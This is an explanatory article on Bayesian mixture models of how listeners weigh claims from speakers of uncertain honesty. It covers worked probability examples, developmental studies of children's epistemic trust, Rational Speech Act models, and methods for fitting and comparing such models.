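# Listeners who do not know whether a speaker is honest: mixture models of trust

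## The listener's problem and the form of the models

Mixture models of trust describe a listener who hears a claim without knowing what kind of speaker made it. The listener may be a judge with a witness, a voter with a newspaper or a client with a broker. The speaker may be reporting what she believes, pushing one conclusion regardless of the facts, guessing, or lying. The listener has to judge from the same words both whether the claim is true and how far to rely on the speaker. These judgments depend on each other, because an unlikely claim is easier to accept from an honest speaker but also gives the listener a reason to doubt her honesty.

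Psychologists use mixture models to explain which adults young children choose to learn from, a subject they call epistemic trust. Linguists apply them to politeness and irony, and economists to slanted news and experts of uncertain quality. The notation differs between fields, but the models all use Bayes' rule, the probability rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, to update the listener's beliefs about the claim and the speaker together.

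### Speaker types and speaker weights

A speaker type is a rule linking the truth to what a speaker says. An honest speaker reports what she believes, but she may be mistaken, so her rule includes an error rate. A partisan speaker favours a particular conclusion whatever the truth is. A random speaker guesses, so what she says does not depend on whether the claim is true. An inverting speaker tends to say the opposite of the truth, so a listener can learn from her message by reversing it. Types classify speakers by what they say rather than by their character, so a sincere speaker who knows nothing about the subject counts as a random speaker.

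The listener's probability that the speaker is of a given type is the speaker weight. Write $s$ for the state of the world (here, whether the claim is true), $m$ for the message, $t$ for the type and $w_t$ for the weight on that type. The probability of hearing the message in a given state is then a sum over types, each type's likelihood multiplied by its weight:

$$P(m \mid s) = \sum_t w_t \, P(m \mid s, t)$$

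This sum is the mixture that gives the models their name. Multiplying it by the prior probability of the state and rescaling gives the listener's new belief about the claim:

$$P(s \mid m) \propto P(s) \sum_t w_t \, P(m \mid s, t)$$

The same ingredients give the new weight on each type. The listener multiplies the old weight by the overall probability that a speaker of that type would have sent the message, averaged over the states:

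$$w_t' \propto w_t \sum_s P(s)\, P(m \mid s, t)$$

Both formulas assume that, before the message, the speaker's type is independent of whether the claim is true. This assumption fails if, for example, honest brokers telephone only when they have something good to offer. The listener then needs a joint prior over claims and types, but the rest of the calculation stays the same.

### A worked example

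Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5. The speaker is either honest and right 90% of the time, or a partisan who always says yes, and the listener gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. The speaker says yes.

If 200 such claims, half of them true, are split evenly between honest speakers and partisans, the honest speakers face 50 true claims and 50 false ones. They say yes to 45 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones, while the partisans say yes to all 100 of theirs. Of the 150 yeses, 95 are for true claims, so a listener who hears a yes should raise their belief in the claim from 0.5 to 95/150, or 0.63. Only 50 of the yeses came from honest speakers, so the weight on honesty falls from 0.5 to 50/150, or 0.33, even though nobody has caught the speaker in an error.

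After a yes, the claim has a probability of 0.90 if the speaker is honest and 0.50 if she is a partisan. The listener can average these two figures, weighting each by the probability of that type of speaker given the message. The listener initially thinks the two types equally likely, but a partisan always says yes, while an honest speaker says it half the time, so hearing a yes raises the probability of a partisan to two thirds. One third of 0.90 plus two thirds of 0.50 gives 0.63 again. Keeping the original equal weights would give 0.70, which is wrong because it ignores what the message reveals about the speaker. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, write the general two-type case in the same way, as an average of the two separate posteriors under updated weights, and note that statisticians call this procedure Bayesian model averaging.

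*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), a study of persuasion in dialogue, uses a similar example. Its honest type recommends something only when it is good, and its dishonest type always recommends. The persuader also talks about her own type. Listeners tend to treat a claim to be entirely honest as cheap talk, meaning a claim anyone can make without penalty. Admitting to being "20% honest, 80% dishonest" works better, as a concession. Under the mixture formula, the recommendation still has a little force after this admission. A listener who accepts the admission, and who began with a probability of 0.5 that the thing recommended is good, ends at 0.56.

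### What moves the weight on honesty

How the weight shifts depends on which alternative to honesty the listener considers. Each row of the table pairs a different alternative with the same honest speaker from the example, who is right 90% of the time and has a starting weight of 0.5.

| Rival type | Belief in the claim after a yes | Weight on honesty, yes unchecked | Weight on honesty, yes turns out true | Weight on honesty, yes turns out false |
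|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan, always says yes | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Random, says yes half the time | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Inverting, right 10% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A checked falsehood lowers the weight in every row, most steeply where the rival is a partisan, because an honest speaker would have said yes to a false claim only one time in ten. A checked truth raises the weight when the rival is a guesser or an inverter. When the rival is a partisan, it reverses only most of the drop caused by the yes. The weight rises from 0.33 to 0.47, still below where it started, because the partisan was certain to say yes to a true claim and the honest speaker might have made a mistake. A true claim is weak evidence of honesty when the speaker would have argued for it anyway. An enemy can also build trust through checked truths on small matters and then use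 it to tell one large lie, as in Joel Sobel's credibility game.

The shortcut gives the right answer, 0.70, in the random row. When the claim starts at even odds, a guesser and an honest speaker each say yes half the time, so hearing yes does not change the weights on the two types. The shortcut is wrong only when the types differ in how often they would send the message.

Suppose the speaker in the original example says no. A partisan would never say no, so the weight on honesty jumps to 1 and belief in the claim drops to 0.10. Lawyers and historians value statements against interest for the same reason, since the speaker had a motive to say the reverse. Noor and Yang derive the general condition that trust in a source rises when, by the listener's own prior, the message was more likely under the trusted account of that source than under the rival account. The weight reaches 1 here only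 because the partisan always says yes. If she says yes 95% of the time instead, a no raises the weight to 0.91. The listener also needs to know which way the speaker leans. If half the weight is on honesty and the rest is split evenly between a partisan who always says yes and one who always says no, a no leaves the weight on honesty at 0.5.

Because the listener judges answers by his own prior, he comes to think better of people who agree with him, without checking anything and without breaking any rule of probability. If he starts out 90% confident in the claim and the alternative to an honest speaker is a guesser, an honest speaker would say yes 82% of the time and a guesser 50%. An unchecked yes therefore raises the weight on honesty to 0.62, and a no cuts it to 0.26. Noor and Yang show that a form of confirmation bias follows from their model in this way.

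Noor and Yang's main result identifies when a listener must be reasoning with a mixture. A listener who trusts a source completely should care only about the ratio of the message's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. How rare the message is overall should make no difference. Noor and Yang call this property Homogeneity, and they prove that a listener who gives it up, while keeping their other axioms of Bayesian updating, must behave as if she put some weight on the stated account of the source and the rest on an alternative. For example, a text message from a sibling's number asking for money looks genuine if the sibling texts regularly but suggests a scammer if the sibling hardly ever texts, even though the ratio is the same in both cases.

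The property helps separate distrust from a general tendency to underreact to evidence. The standard models of underreaction preserve Homogeneity because they change how strongly beliefs respond to the likelihood ratio, regardless of how rare the signal is. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which subjects revised their beliefs less, on average, when the signal was rarer under both states, with the ratio and the prior fixed. This result favours a mixture model over a fixed discount on everything a source says, though an average across subjects cannot show how many of them reason this way.

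### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how informative the speaker's messages are. In the worked example, the listener's 0.63 is calibrated if half of the speakers he meets are honest, because 63% of the claims that receive a yes will then be true. If 80% of them are honest, the right figure is 0.77 and he trusts too little. If only 10% are, it is 0.52 and he trusts too much. He applies Bayes' rule correctly in all three cases, so any miscalibration comes from the weights he started with or his model of the types.

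Calibrated trust is also different from a high weight on honesty. A listener who is certain that a speaker is inverting puts no weight on honesty, but he can learn as much from her as from an honest speaker by reversing what she says. In the table's last row, the listener cannot tell whether the speaker is honest or inverting, so he learns nothing and his belief stays at 0.5.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) reduces the listener's problem to a single number, an estimate of the speaker's reliability. A language model has to judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from. It sees one chip itself, and a simulated reporter announces the colour of another. The reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the researchers do not tell the model this. The model must choose its own estimate of the reporter's reliability, where 0.8 is calibrated trust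 and 0.5 gives the report no weight. The researchers instruct the model to use Bayes' rule for the rest of the calculation, so the description of the reporter can affect the answer only through that estimate.

Distrust of a source is sometimes confused with doubt about the claim. An uninformative message should leave the listener's prior unchanged. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026) models readers for whom a source of low credibility pushes the prior towards even odds. A reader who gave a claim a probability of 0.1 would then become more inclined to believe it after seeing it in a disreputable place. Madhyastha offers this as a description of how people with limited attention fall back on agnosticism, but it would be a mistaken standard for how they should reason.

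### Ignorance or ill will

A speaker who turns out to be wrong may have lacked the facts or meant to mislead. A listener should ignore the next message from an ignorant speaker, but can infer the opposite of what a well-informed liar says. Listeners therefore need to adjust their belief in a message for both the speaker's competence and her motives, which is called vigilance.

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a model of how children separate the two when adults teach them the names of objects. The learner hears a label $\ell$ and infers three things together: the correct label $s$, whether the informant is knowledgeable ($k$), and whether she is trying to help or to hinder ($h$):

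$$P(s, k, h \mid \ell) \propto P(\ell \mid s, k, h)\, P(s)\, P(k)\, P(h)$$

Between the truth and the spoken label stands the informant's own belief $b$, which the learner cannot see and has to average over:

$$P(\ell \mid s, k, h) = \sum_b P(\ell \mid b, h)\, P(b \mid k, s)$$

A knowledgeable informant always believes the correct label, and an ignorant one believes a label picked at random from the possible ones. A helpful informant tends to choose the label most likely to lead the learner to the informant's own belief, and an unhelpful one tends to avoid that label. When the child already knows the object's name, the prior on $s$ puts all its probability on the correct label, so whatever the informant says is evidence only about the informant, like a claim the listener has checked.

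An informant can be knowledgeable or ignorant, and can intend to help or to deceive. *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) points out that these four kinds of informant produce only three kinds of behaviour, because the two ignorant kinds are right equally often. With four possible labels, a knowledgeable helper is always right and a knowledgeable deceiver is always wrong. An ignorant helper guesses and is right one time in four. An ignorant deceiver also guesses, but then gives one of the three labels she does not believe. Her guess is wrong three times in four, and she then has a one in three chance of giving the correct label, so she is also right one time in four.

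The next table applies these rules to a learner who starts with a probability of 0.6 that an informant is knowledgeable and 0.6 that she is helpful. The calculation simplifies the full model by keeping the informant's traits fixed from one label to the next.

| Informant | Chance of a correct label | Starting probability | After one error | After four errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
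| Knowledgeable and unhelpful | 0 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Ignorant and helpful | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Ignorant and unhelpful | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

After one mistake, the listener considers ignorance slightly more likely than deception, with probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.44. After four mistakes in a row, deception becomes more likely, because a speaker who was guessing would probably have been right at least once, and being consistently wrong takes knowledge. Eaves and Shafto report the same tendency in the full model, where the listener judges an informant who repeatedly mislabels objects to be knowledgeable and deceptive.

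Shafto and colleagues compared their model with the choices of four-year-olds in four published experiments. In one, two informants named familiar objects with different rates of accuracy, and the children then chose whom to ask about a new object. The model predicts a strong preference when one informant was always right and the other always wrong, and little or no preference when the rates were 75% and 25%. In the second, children chose between their own preschool teacher and a stranger, and they switched to the stranger after the teacher mislabelled objects they knew, as the model predicts. In the third, which used no familiar objects, three informants agreed on a label and one dissented. The children sided with the majority, as they should if the informants speak independently, because guessers and deceivers seldom give the same answer.

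The fourth experiment, by Mascaro and Sperber, dealt with deceit directly. A puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and then pointed to a cup. At first, all the four-year-olds looked under the cup it pointed to. After an experimenter told them that the puppet always told lies, about 77% chose the other cup. With only two cups, a known liar is as useful as a known truth-teller, but with four options, a lie would rule out only one.

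The best-fitting priors for the four-year-olds were 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.6 for knowledge, a mild presumption in favour of other people. The correlation between the model's predictions and the children's choices was 0.82. The paper's main text gives that figure for all four experiments, but its appendix gives it for the two that Shafto and colleagues fitted jointly. They chose separate priors for the teacher and the lying puppet. When they fitted the priors to one of the two joint experiments and used them to predict the results of both, the correlation was 0.72 or 0.63, depending on which experiment they used. The model therefore accounts well for the pattern of choices, but the exact numbers are rather less certain.

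Three-year-olds behave much like four-year-olds in the first three experiments but quite differently in the last, where they follow the puppet's finger whether or not someone has called it a liar. Shafto and colleagues reproduce this by giving younger children a prior of 0.9 on helpfulness and making it harder to shift. Their model is hierarchical. Each informant has her own rate of being helpful, drawn from a distribution describing people in general. That distribution has a mean (the bias) and a strength, which works like a number of past observations. The strength was 1 for four-year-olds and 3 for three-year-olds. If children could observe helpfulness directly, a single unhelpful act would lower a four-year-old's expectation from 0.6 to 0.3 and a three-year-old's from 0.9 to 0.68. It would take three such acts to bring the three-year-old's expectation below one half.

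This match is qualitative, and the procedure allowed a difference to appear only in helpfulness, because Shafto and colleagues held the prior on knowledge at the four-year-olds' value, raised the strengths by hand and searched only over helpfulness. They also allow that three-year-olds may not know what "liar" means. Eaves and Shafto's later study partly addresses both concerns. It covers 11 studies with 24 conditions, from infants of eight months to adults, and leaves all the priors free. Beliefs about helpfulness still change with age, from a rigid expectation of help at 18 months to a more neutral one at five and a half, while beliefs about knowledge show no marked change. One of the 11 studies involved no talk of liars. An adult pointed to the empty cup on ten consecutive trials, and although the children saw the result each time, three-year-olds were still fooled more often than four-year-olds.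 The three-year-olds did better when the adult placed a marker on the cup instead of pointing, which suggests that their expectation of help depends partly on the gesture. Eaves and Shafto acknowledge that helpfulness stands out partly because they included experiments on deception.

*Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning* (Tripp, Feldman and Idsardi, 2021) extends the hierarchy to social groups. An informant's chance of being knowledgeable depends on her group, so an infant can have expectations about a stranger. The model leaves out deliberate deceivers, so an error can count only against a speaker's knowledge. That may be adequate for infants learning a dialect, but it would not be for a juror, who must also consider whether a witness is lying.

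### Likelihoods from a speaker's aims

The worked example assumes a rule for each speaker, either always saying yes or being right nine times in ten. The Rational Speech Act framework, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, instead derives such rules from the speaker's goals. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out its basic version in three steps.

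The first is a literal listener, who takes a message at face value and ignores why the speaker chose it. On hearing an utterance $u$ he discards every state in which $u$ is false and keeps his prior over the rest. Here $u(s)$ equals 1 if $u$ is true in state $s$ and 0 if it is false:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P_{L_0}(s)\,[[u]](s)$$

The second is a speaker who chooses by utility. An utterance is useful to her if it leads the literal listener towards the true state, and less useful if it is costly to produce, with cost $C(u)$:

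$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how reliably she picks the best option. The third step is a pragmatic listener, who asks what a speaker with those aims would have said in each possible state of the world, and applies Bayes' rule to the answer:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{L_1}(s)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid s)$$

Scontras and colleagues illustrate this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say one word. On hearing "blue", the literal listener divides his belief equally between the two blue objects. But a speaker who meant the blue circle could have identified it by saying "circle". With $\alpha$ at 1 and equal costs, she says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. A speaker who meant the blue square has no word that identifies it, and says "blue"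 half the time. The pragmatic listener compares one half with one third and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle, because a speaker who meant the circle would more often have said "circle".

This basic speaker is always cooperative and never lies. If an utterance is false in the true state, the literal listener would give that state a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the speaker never chooses that utterance. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a paper on figurative language, proves a matching result for the listener, who can never reach an interpretation that the literal meaning excludes. A model in which speakers never lie cannot describe a listener who worries that they might, and Madhyastha, following Goodman and Stuhlmüller, considers the assumption of cooperative speakers the framework's most limiting idealisation.

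The remedy is to give the speaker other aims and make the listener unsure which she has. Scontras and colleagues describe a version for white lies, which Yoon and colleagues developed. The speaker wants to inform her friend about his haircut and also wants him to feel good, and a number $x$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s, x) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[x \log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + (1-x)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{L_0}(s' \mid u)}[V(s')] - C(u)]\big)$$

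$V$ is the value that the listener places on each state he might believe himself to be in. At $x = 1$ this is the cooperative speaker again. At $x = 0$ the true state drops out of the formula altogether and she praises every haircut alike, which makes her a partisan in the sense defined above. The balance $x$ is therefore a speaker type, and the pragmatic listener can infer it jointly with the state:

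$$P_{L_1}(s, x \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P(x)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid s, x)$$

Summing over $x$ recovers the mixture formula, with $P(x)$ as the speaker weights. Yoon and colleagues showed that, as with the checked claim, the model can infer the speaker's likely goals from her compliment and the truth about the haircut. They also showed that it can infer the likely truth from the compliment and her goals. Other aims can be modelled in the same way. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) adds a persuasive utility, which rewards the speaker for moving the listener towards her preferred conclusion.

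### Two quantities called mixture weights

The work of Barnett and colleagues contains weights of two kinds, and it is easy to take one for the other. In an appendix they consider a listener who does not know how biased the speaker is and holds a prior over the possible degrees of bias. Those are speaker weights: they belong to the listener, they concern the speaker, and each message revises them. When they fit their models to data, they treat each participant's answer as a blend of what a literal listener and a pragmatic listener would say. The blending weight there is a population weight, the analyst's estimate of the share of listeners who reason in a given way. No participant needs to have any view about it. (The $x$ in the haircut model, which Scontras and colleagues call a mixture parameter, is different again, since it balances two motives inside one speaker.)

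Confusing the two can reverse the reading of an experiment. Suppose participants hear the yes from the worked example and report an average belief of 0.70. Every participant may put a weight of two thirds on honesty, for which 0.70 is the correct answer. Alternatively, half may be certain that the speaker is honest and answer 0.90, while the other half dismiss her and stay at 0.50, so that nobody is in doubt about her. Individual answers would distinguish the two cases, because they would form one cluster in the first and two in the second. Another test would be to tell participants that the yes was false and then have the same speaker say yes to a new claim. The doubters' belief in the new claim should reach only 0.54, while the divided group would still average 0.70 because its members had already made up their minds about her.

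## How the models are fitted and checked

Fitting a model of trust to behaviour takes two models, one inside the other. The inner one is the Bayesian model of the listener, which computes a belief from a message and a set of speaker weights. The outer one is the analyst's statistical model of listeners' answers, which allows for slips, rounding and careless clicking. In the worked example, a literal judge who hears the yes treats it as an honest speaker's report and gives the claim a probability of 0.90, while a pragmatic judge allows for the chance that the speaker is the partisan and gives it 0.63. Few judges will report exactly either number, so the analyst adds a noise term, which sets the probability of each possible answer given the judge's belief.

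For answers on a slider, the noise term is often a normal distribution centred on the belief. Barnett and colleagues use one with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and add a constant offset in case participants favour one end of the slider. More noise makes it harder to infer a judge's type from an answer. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the literal judge is 38 times as likely as the pragmatic one to answer 0.90. With 0.3, the literal judge is only 1.5 times as likely to do so, and the analyst needs many more judges to tell the types apart.

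### Estimating a population weight

Suppose first that the analyst knows each judge's type, and that 8 judges out of 10 are pragmatic. The likelihood is the probability of that result for each possible value of the population weight $\pi$, the share of pragmatic judges in the population:

$$P(\text{8 of 10} \mid \pi) \propto \pi^8 (1-\pi)^2$$

It is highest at $\pi = 0.80$, the maximum likelihood estimate. A Bayesian analyst also has a prior. The Beta(2,2) prior is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, so it mildly favours values near one half. Multiplying the two gives the posterior:

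$$P(\pi \mid \text{8 of 10}) \propto \pi^9 (1-\pi)^3$$

The posterior is a Beta(10,4) distribution. Its peak, at 9/12 or 0.75, is the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, the value with the highest posterior probability. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate equals the maximum likelihood estimate. The posterior mean is 10/14, or 0.71, which is lower than the peak because the distribution has a longer tail on the left. None of the three estimates shows how much uncertainty remains with only ten judges. The central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.46 to 0.91. With 80 pragmatic judges out of 100, the MAP estimate and the mean would both be 0.79, and the choice of prior would hardly matter.

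### When each judge's type is hidden

In a real experiment the analyst sees only the judges' answers, not their types. Suppose a pragmatic judge gives a low answer 90% of the time, a literal judge does so 20% of the time, and 8 of the 10 answers are low. If $\pi$ is the share of pragmatic judges, the probability of a low answer is $0.2 + 0.7\pi$, which equals 0.8 when $\pi$ is 0.86. Assuming that every low answer came from a pragmatic judge would give an estimate of 0.80, which is too low because more pragmatic judges give high answers than literal judges give low ones. With the Beta(2,2) prior, the MAP estimate is 0.75. The prior moves the estimate by 0.11, compared with 0.05 when the types were known, because an answer carries less information than a known type. The posterior standard deviation also grows, from 0.12 to 0.15.

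For answers on a continuous scale, write $f_P(y)$ for the probability density of answer $y$ from a pragmatic judge and $f_L(y)$ for its density from a literal one. The likelihood multiplies one mixture per judge:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid \pi) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big[\pi f_P(y_i) + (1-\pi) f_L(y_i)\big]$$

The same terms give the probability that a particular judge is pragmatic:

$$r_i = \frac{\pi f_P(y_i)}{\pi f_P(y_i) + (1-\pi) f_L(y_i)}$$

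With a noise term of 0.1, a judge who answers 0.75 is pragmatic with probability 0.60 if the population is evenly split, and 0.86 if 80% of it is pragmatic. The other judges' answers therefore affect how the analyst classifies this judge, as in any hierarchical model. One way to find the best $\pi$ is to guess a value, compute every $r_i$, set $\pi$ to their average, and repeat until $\pi$ stops changing.

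This likelihood mixes response distributions. Averaging the two predictions instead would give every judge the same intermediate belief, 0.765 with an even split. Both models predict the same mean answer, as with the divided group in the previous section, so only individual answers can distinguish them. With a noise term of 0.05, an answer of 0.90 is about 19 times as probable under the mixture as under the averaged model, while 0.765 is about 38 times as probable under the averaged model.

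### Sampling from the posterior

With one unknown weight, the posterior is a curve that is easy to plot. With a weight for each type, a noise term and a hidden type for every participant, it has too many dimensions to plot. Analysts instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that move through the possible parameter values and spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The visited values serve as a sample from the posterior. For example, 95% of the draws in a large sample from the Beta(10,4) posterior would lie above one half, so the probability that most of the population is pragmatic is 0.95.

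The analyst runs several chains from different starting points and discards the early draws from each, which depend on where the chain started. A statistic called R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when the chains have settled on the same distribution.

Mixture models can suffer from label switching. If the analyst estimates the two types' typical answers from the data, a fit with type A at 0.63 and type B at 0.90 is as good as one with the names exchanged. If a chain spends equal time in the two versions, the average for both types will be 0.765, which is typical of neither. The usual remedies are to require that type A have the lower answer, or to define each type by a rule that produces a pattern of answers the other type's rule cannot. Theories of literal and pragmatic listeners provide such rules, unless the fitted noise is so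 great that the types behave alike.

### Comparing models by prediction

A model with more types can always match the data at least as well as one with fewer, so analysts compare models by how well they predict data they have not seen. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, set out two ways to estimate this from a single data set. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes each observation in turn, fits the model to the rest, and records the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the missing observation:

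$$\text{elpd}_{\text{loo}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

ELPD stands for expected log predictive density, and higher is better. Of the ten judges of known type, eight are pragmatic and two are literal. When one judge is left out, the model fitted to the other nine gives that judge's true type a probability of 9/13 if the judge is pragmatic and 3/13 if literal. The logarithms of these probabilities, summed over all ten judges, come to −5.87. A rival model that fixes the weight at one half scores −6.93. The model with the estimated weight does better by 1.06, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.5, so ten judges are too few to show which model predicts better.

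WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, avoids removing anything. It scores each observation with the model fitted to all the data, then subtracts a penalty for having used the same data twice. The penalty is the posterior variance of each observation's log probability, summed over observations:

$$\text{elpd}_{\text{waic}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Var}_{\text{post}}\big[\log p(y_i \mid \theta)\big]$$

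$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. For the ten judges, the uncorrected score is −5.20 and the penalty is 0.67, which gives −5.87 again. WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation agree for large samples but can differ in small ones. Vehtari and colleagues find WAIC unreliable when any single variance exceeds 0.4, and prefer leave-one-out when priors are weak or a few observations have great influence. Many papers multiply WAIC by −2, so that lower is better.

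Refitting a slow model once per observation can take days. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) instead reuses the draws from the full fit, giving more weight to draws under which the omitted observation was improbable. A few draws can dominate the result, so the method smooths the largest weights and computes a number, $k$, that measures how heavy their tail is. Vehtari and colleagues recommend refitting when $k$ exceeds 0.7. In *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, Vehtari and Bockting (2026) tested the methods on 37 combinations of models and data sets and concluded that PSIS should be trusted only when every $k$ is below 0.7. They also found that refitting, usually treated as the gold standard, can also go wrong, for example when one observation is an extreme outlier.

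The analyst must also decide whether to test the model by leaving out single answers or whole judges. If a judge gives 24 answers and the analyst removes one, the judge's type can largely be inferred from the other 23, so the test is whether the model can predict a listener it already has data on. Removing all 24 tests whether it can predict a new listener, which depends on the population weights. This second test is the relevant one for claims about how listeners in general reason. It is also harder to compute, because a whole judge influences the fit more than one answer does. Vehtari and Bockting get more accurate results by averaging over the missing judge's parameters, which for a hidden type means summing over the types.

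A Bayes factor compares two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the whole data set, each averaged over that model's prior. For the ten judges, the data are 2.1 times as probable under the model with a Beta(2,2) prior on the weight as under the model with a fixed weight of one half, which is weak evidence for the first model. Because of this averaging, a vague prior counts against a model even if the model fits well once its parameters are set.

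### Posterior predictive checks

Model comparison ranks the candidate models, but all of them may fit the data poorly. A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from a fitted model. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, repeats this many times, and looks for features of the real data that the simulations rarely reproduce.

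In an invented example, ten of 20 judges give answers spread between 0.58 and 0.68, and the other ten give answers between 0.85 and 0.95. A one-type model fits these answers with a mean of 0.765 and a standard deviation of 0.14. A two-type model fits them with two equally weighted types, centred at 0.63 and 0.90, each with a standard deviation of 0.03.

| Feature | Invented data | One-type simulations | Two-type simulations |
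|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 0.765 | 0.765 on average | 0.765 on average |
| Answers between 0.70 and 0.83 | 0 of 20 | about 7 of 20 | fewer than 1 of 20 |
| Simulated data sets with no answer in that range | – | fewer than 1 in 1,000 | about 4 in 5 |

The one-type model matches the mean answer perfectly, but it predicts the most answers in the middle of the range, where listeners gave none. The check reveals this only because the analyst chose to look there. An analyst who checked only the means would have kept the wrong model.

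### Gricean listeners on average

*Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) found such a discrepancy in real data. Participants saw three figures, each a robot or a coloured monster with a hat or scarf, and a picture message showing one feature of the intended figure. The message supposedly came from an earlier participant, who had no message for "robot" or "scarf". On a simple trial, the message might be a red hat, worn by both a robot and a green monster. A sender who meant the monster could have sent "green monster", so the robot is the better guess. On a complex trial, a green monster and a purple monster both wear red hats, and the third figure is another purple monster. A sender who meant the green monster could have sent "green monster", but "purple monster" would fit two figures, so the red hat points to the purple monster wearing it.

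Franke and Degen distinguish three types of listener. Literal listeners choose at random between the two figures with red hats. Exhaustive listeners assume that the sender picks any true message at random. They solve the simple trial, because such a sender would always use the hat for the robot but only half the time for the monster. On the complex trial, they have no basis for choosing. Gricean listeners, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, assume that the sender picks the most informative message, and they solve both trials. Exhaustive and Gricean listeners are both pragmatic listeners in the sense used here.

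Franke and Degen analysed data from 51 participants, who chose the target on 77% of simple trials and 57% of complex ones. A model that treats everyone as Gricean, with some noise and an allowance for eye-catching figures, made predictions that correlated at 0.997 with the average choices in this experiment and a companion one on speakers. The correlation is inflated by trials with only one possible answer, which any listener would get right.

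Franke and Degen then fitted a hierarchical model in which each participant has a hidden type, drawn from a population distribution. The three population weights had a Dirichlet(1,1,1) prior, which makes every combination equally likely. Two parameters, shared by all participants, set how consistently people follow their type's rule and how often they choose something impossible. They kept 10,000 posterior draws after discarding 10,000, and R-hat was below 1.1 for every continuous parameter.

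| Type of listener | Population weight, posterior mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.44 |
| Exhaustive | 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.70 |
| Gricean | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.24 |

The type that described the average well was the least common. Only three participants were hard to classify. Franke and Degen could not compute a Bayes factor for an entirely Gricean population, so they tested one that was 95% Gricean, and the data favoured the mixed model by about 36 billion to one. For speakers, most of whom behaved as Grice would expect, the data favoured a 95% Gricean population over the mixed model by about 4 to 1, but favoured the mixed model over a 99% Gricean population by about 250 to 1.

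### What a good fit cannot establish

A model can reproduce the pattern of answers and still be wrong about how people reach them. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, repeated Franke and Degen's experiment and asked participants to explain a choice of each kind. Of the correct answers on simple trials, 27.5% came from strategies other than reasoning about alternative messages or guessing. Most of these participants matched pictures, for instance by choosing the robot because its hat faced the same way as the hat in the message. Their scores were often near perfect, so a model fitted to choices alone would classify them as sophisticated reasoners. When Mayn and Demberg made every feature available as a message, which removes the basis for the inference on simple trials, participants using these strategies still chose the "correct" figure 89% of the time. Replacing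 the monsters with coloured shapes almost eliminated the problem.

Fitting the model also can't reveal types that aren't on its list, because it must assign everyone to a listed type. When Mayn and Demberg used a clustering method to find the groups, they got four. Three roughly matched Franke and Degen's types, and the fourth consisted of a few people who did worse than chance on simple trials.

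Listeners may not even have a fixed type. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, argue that people start with an easy strategy and try harder ones when it fails. Their simulations of listeners who learn this way reproduced the known differences between individuals. In a follow-up experiment, people who kept looking for solutions longer also gave more pragmatic answers. If so, a population weight partly measures how far participants have got by the end of the experiment. Franke and Degen checked for learning during their listener experiment and found none. But in a later sample of 254 people, which Duff and colleagues discuss, the groups were less distinct and their sizes quite different, at about 34% literal, 26% exhaustive and 40% Gricean. The weights from one experiment are therefore a poor guide to the share of literal listeners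 in the general population.

### Parameter recovery and identification

Before trusting an estimate, an analyst can check the method by parameter recovery, which means simulating data with known parameter values, fitting the model to them, and comparing the estimates with the true values. Suppose the true population weight is 0.8 and, as before, pragmatic judges give low answers 90% of the time and literal judges 20%. With 10 judges per simulated experiment, the estimates scatter around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.19, and with 200 judges about 0.04. If the two types gave low answers 60% and 50% of the time, the standard deviation with 200 judges would be about 0.35, and the estimate would be almost worthless. Parameter recovery is especially useful for models with many parameters, such as the one in *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025), which has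 nine for each participant.

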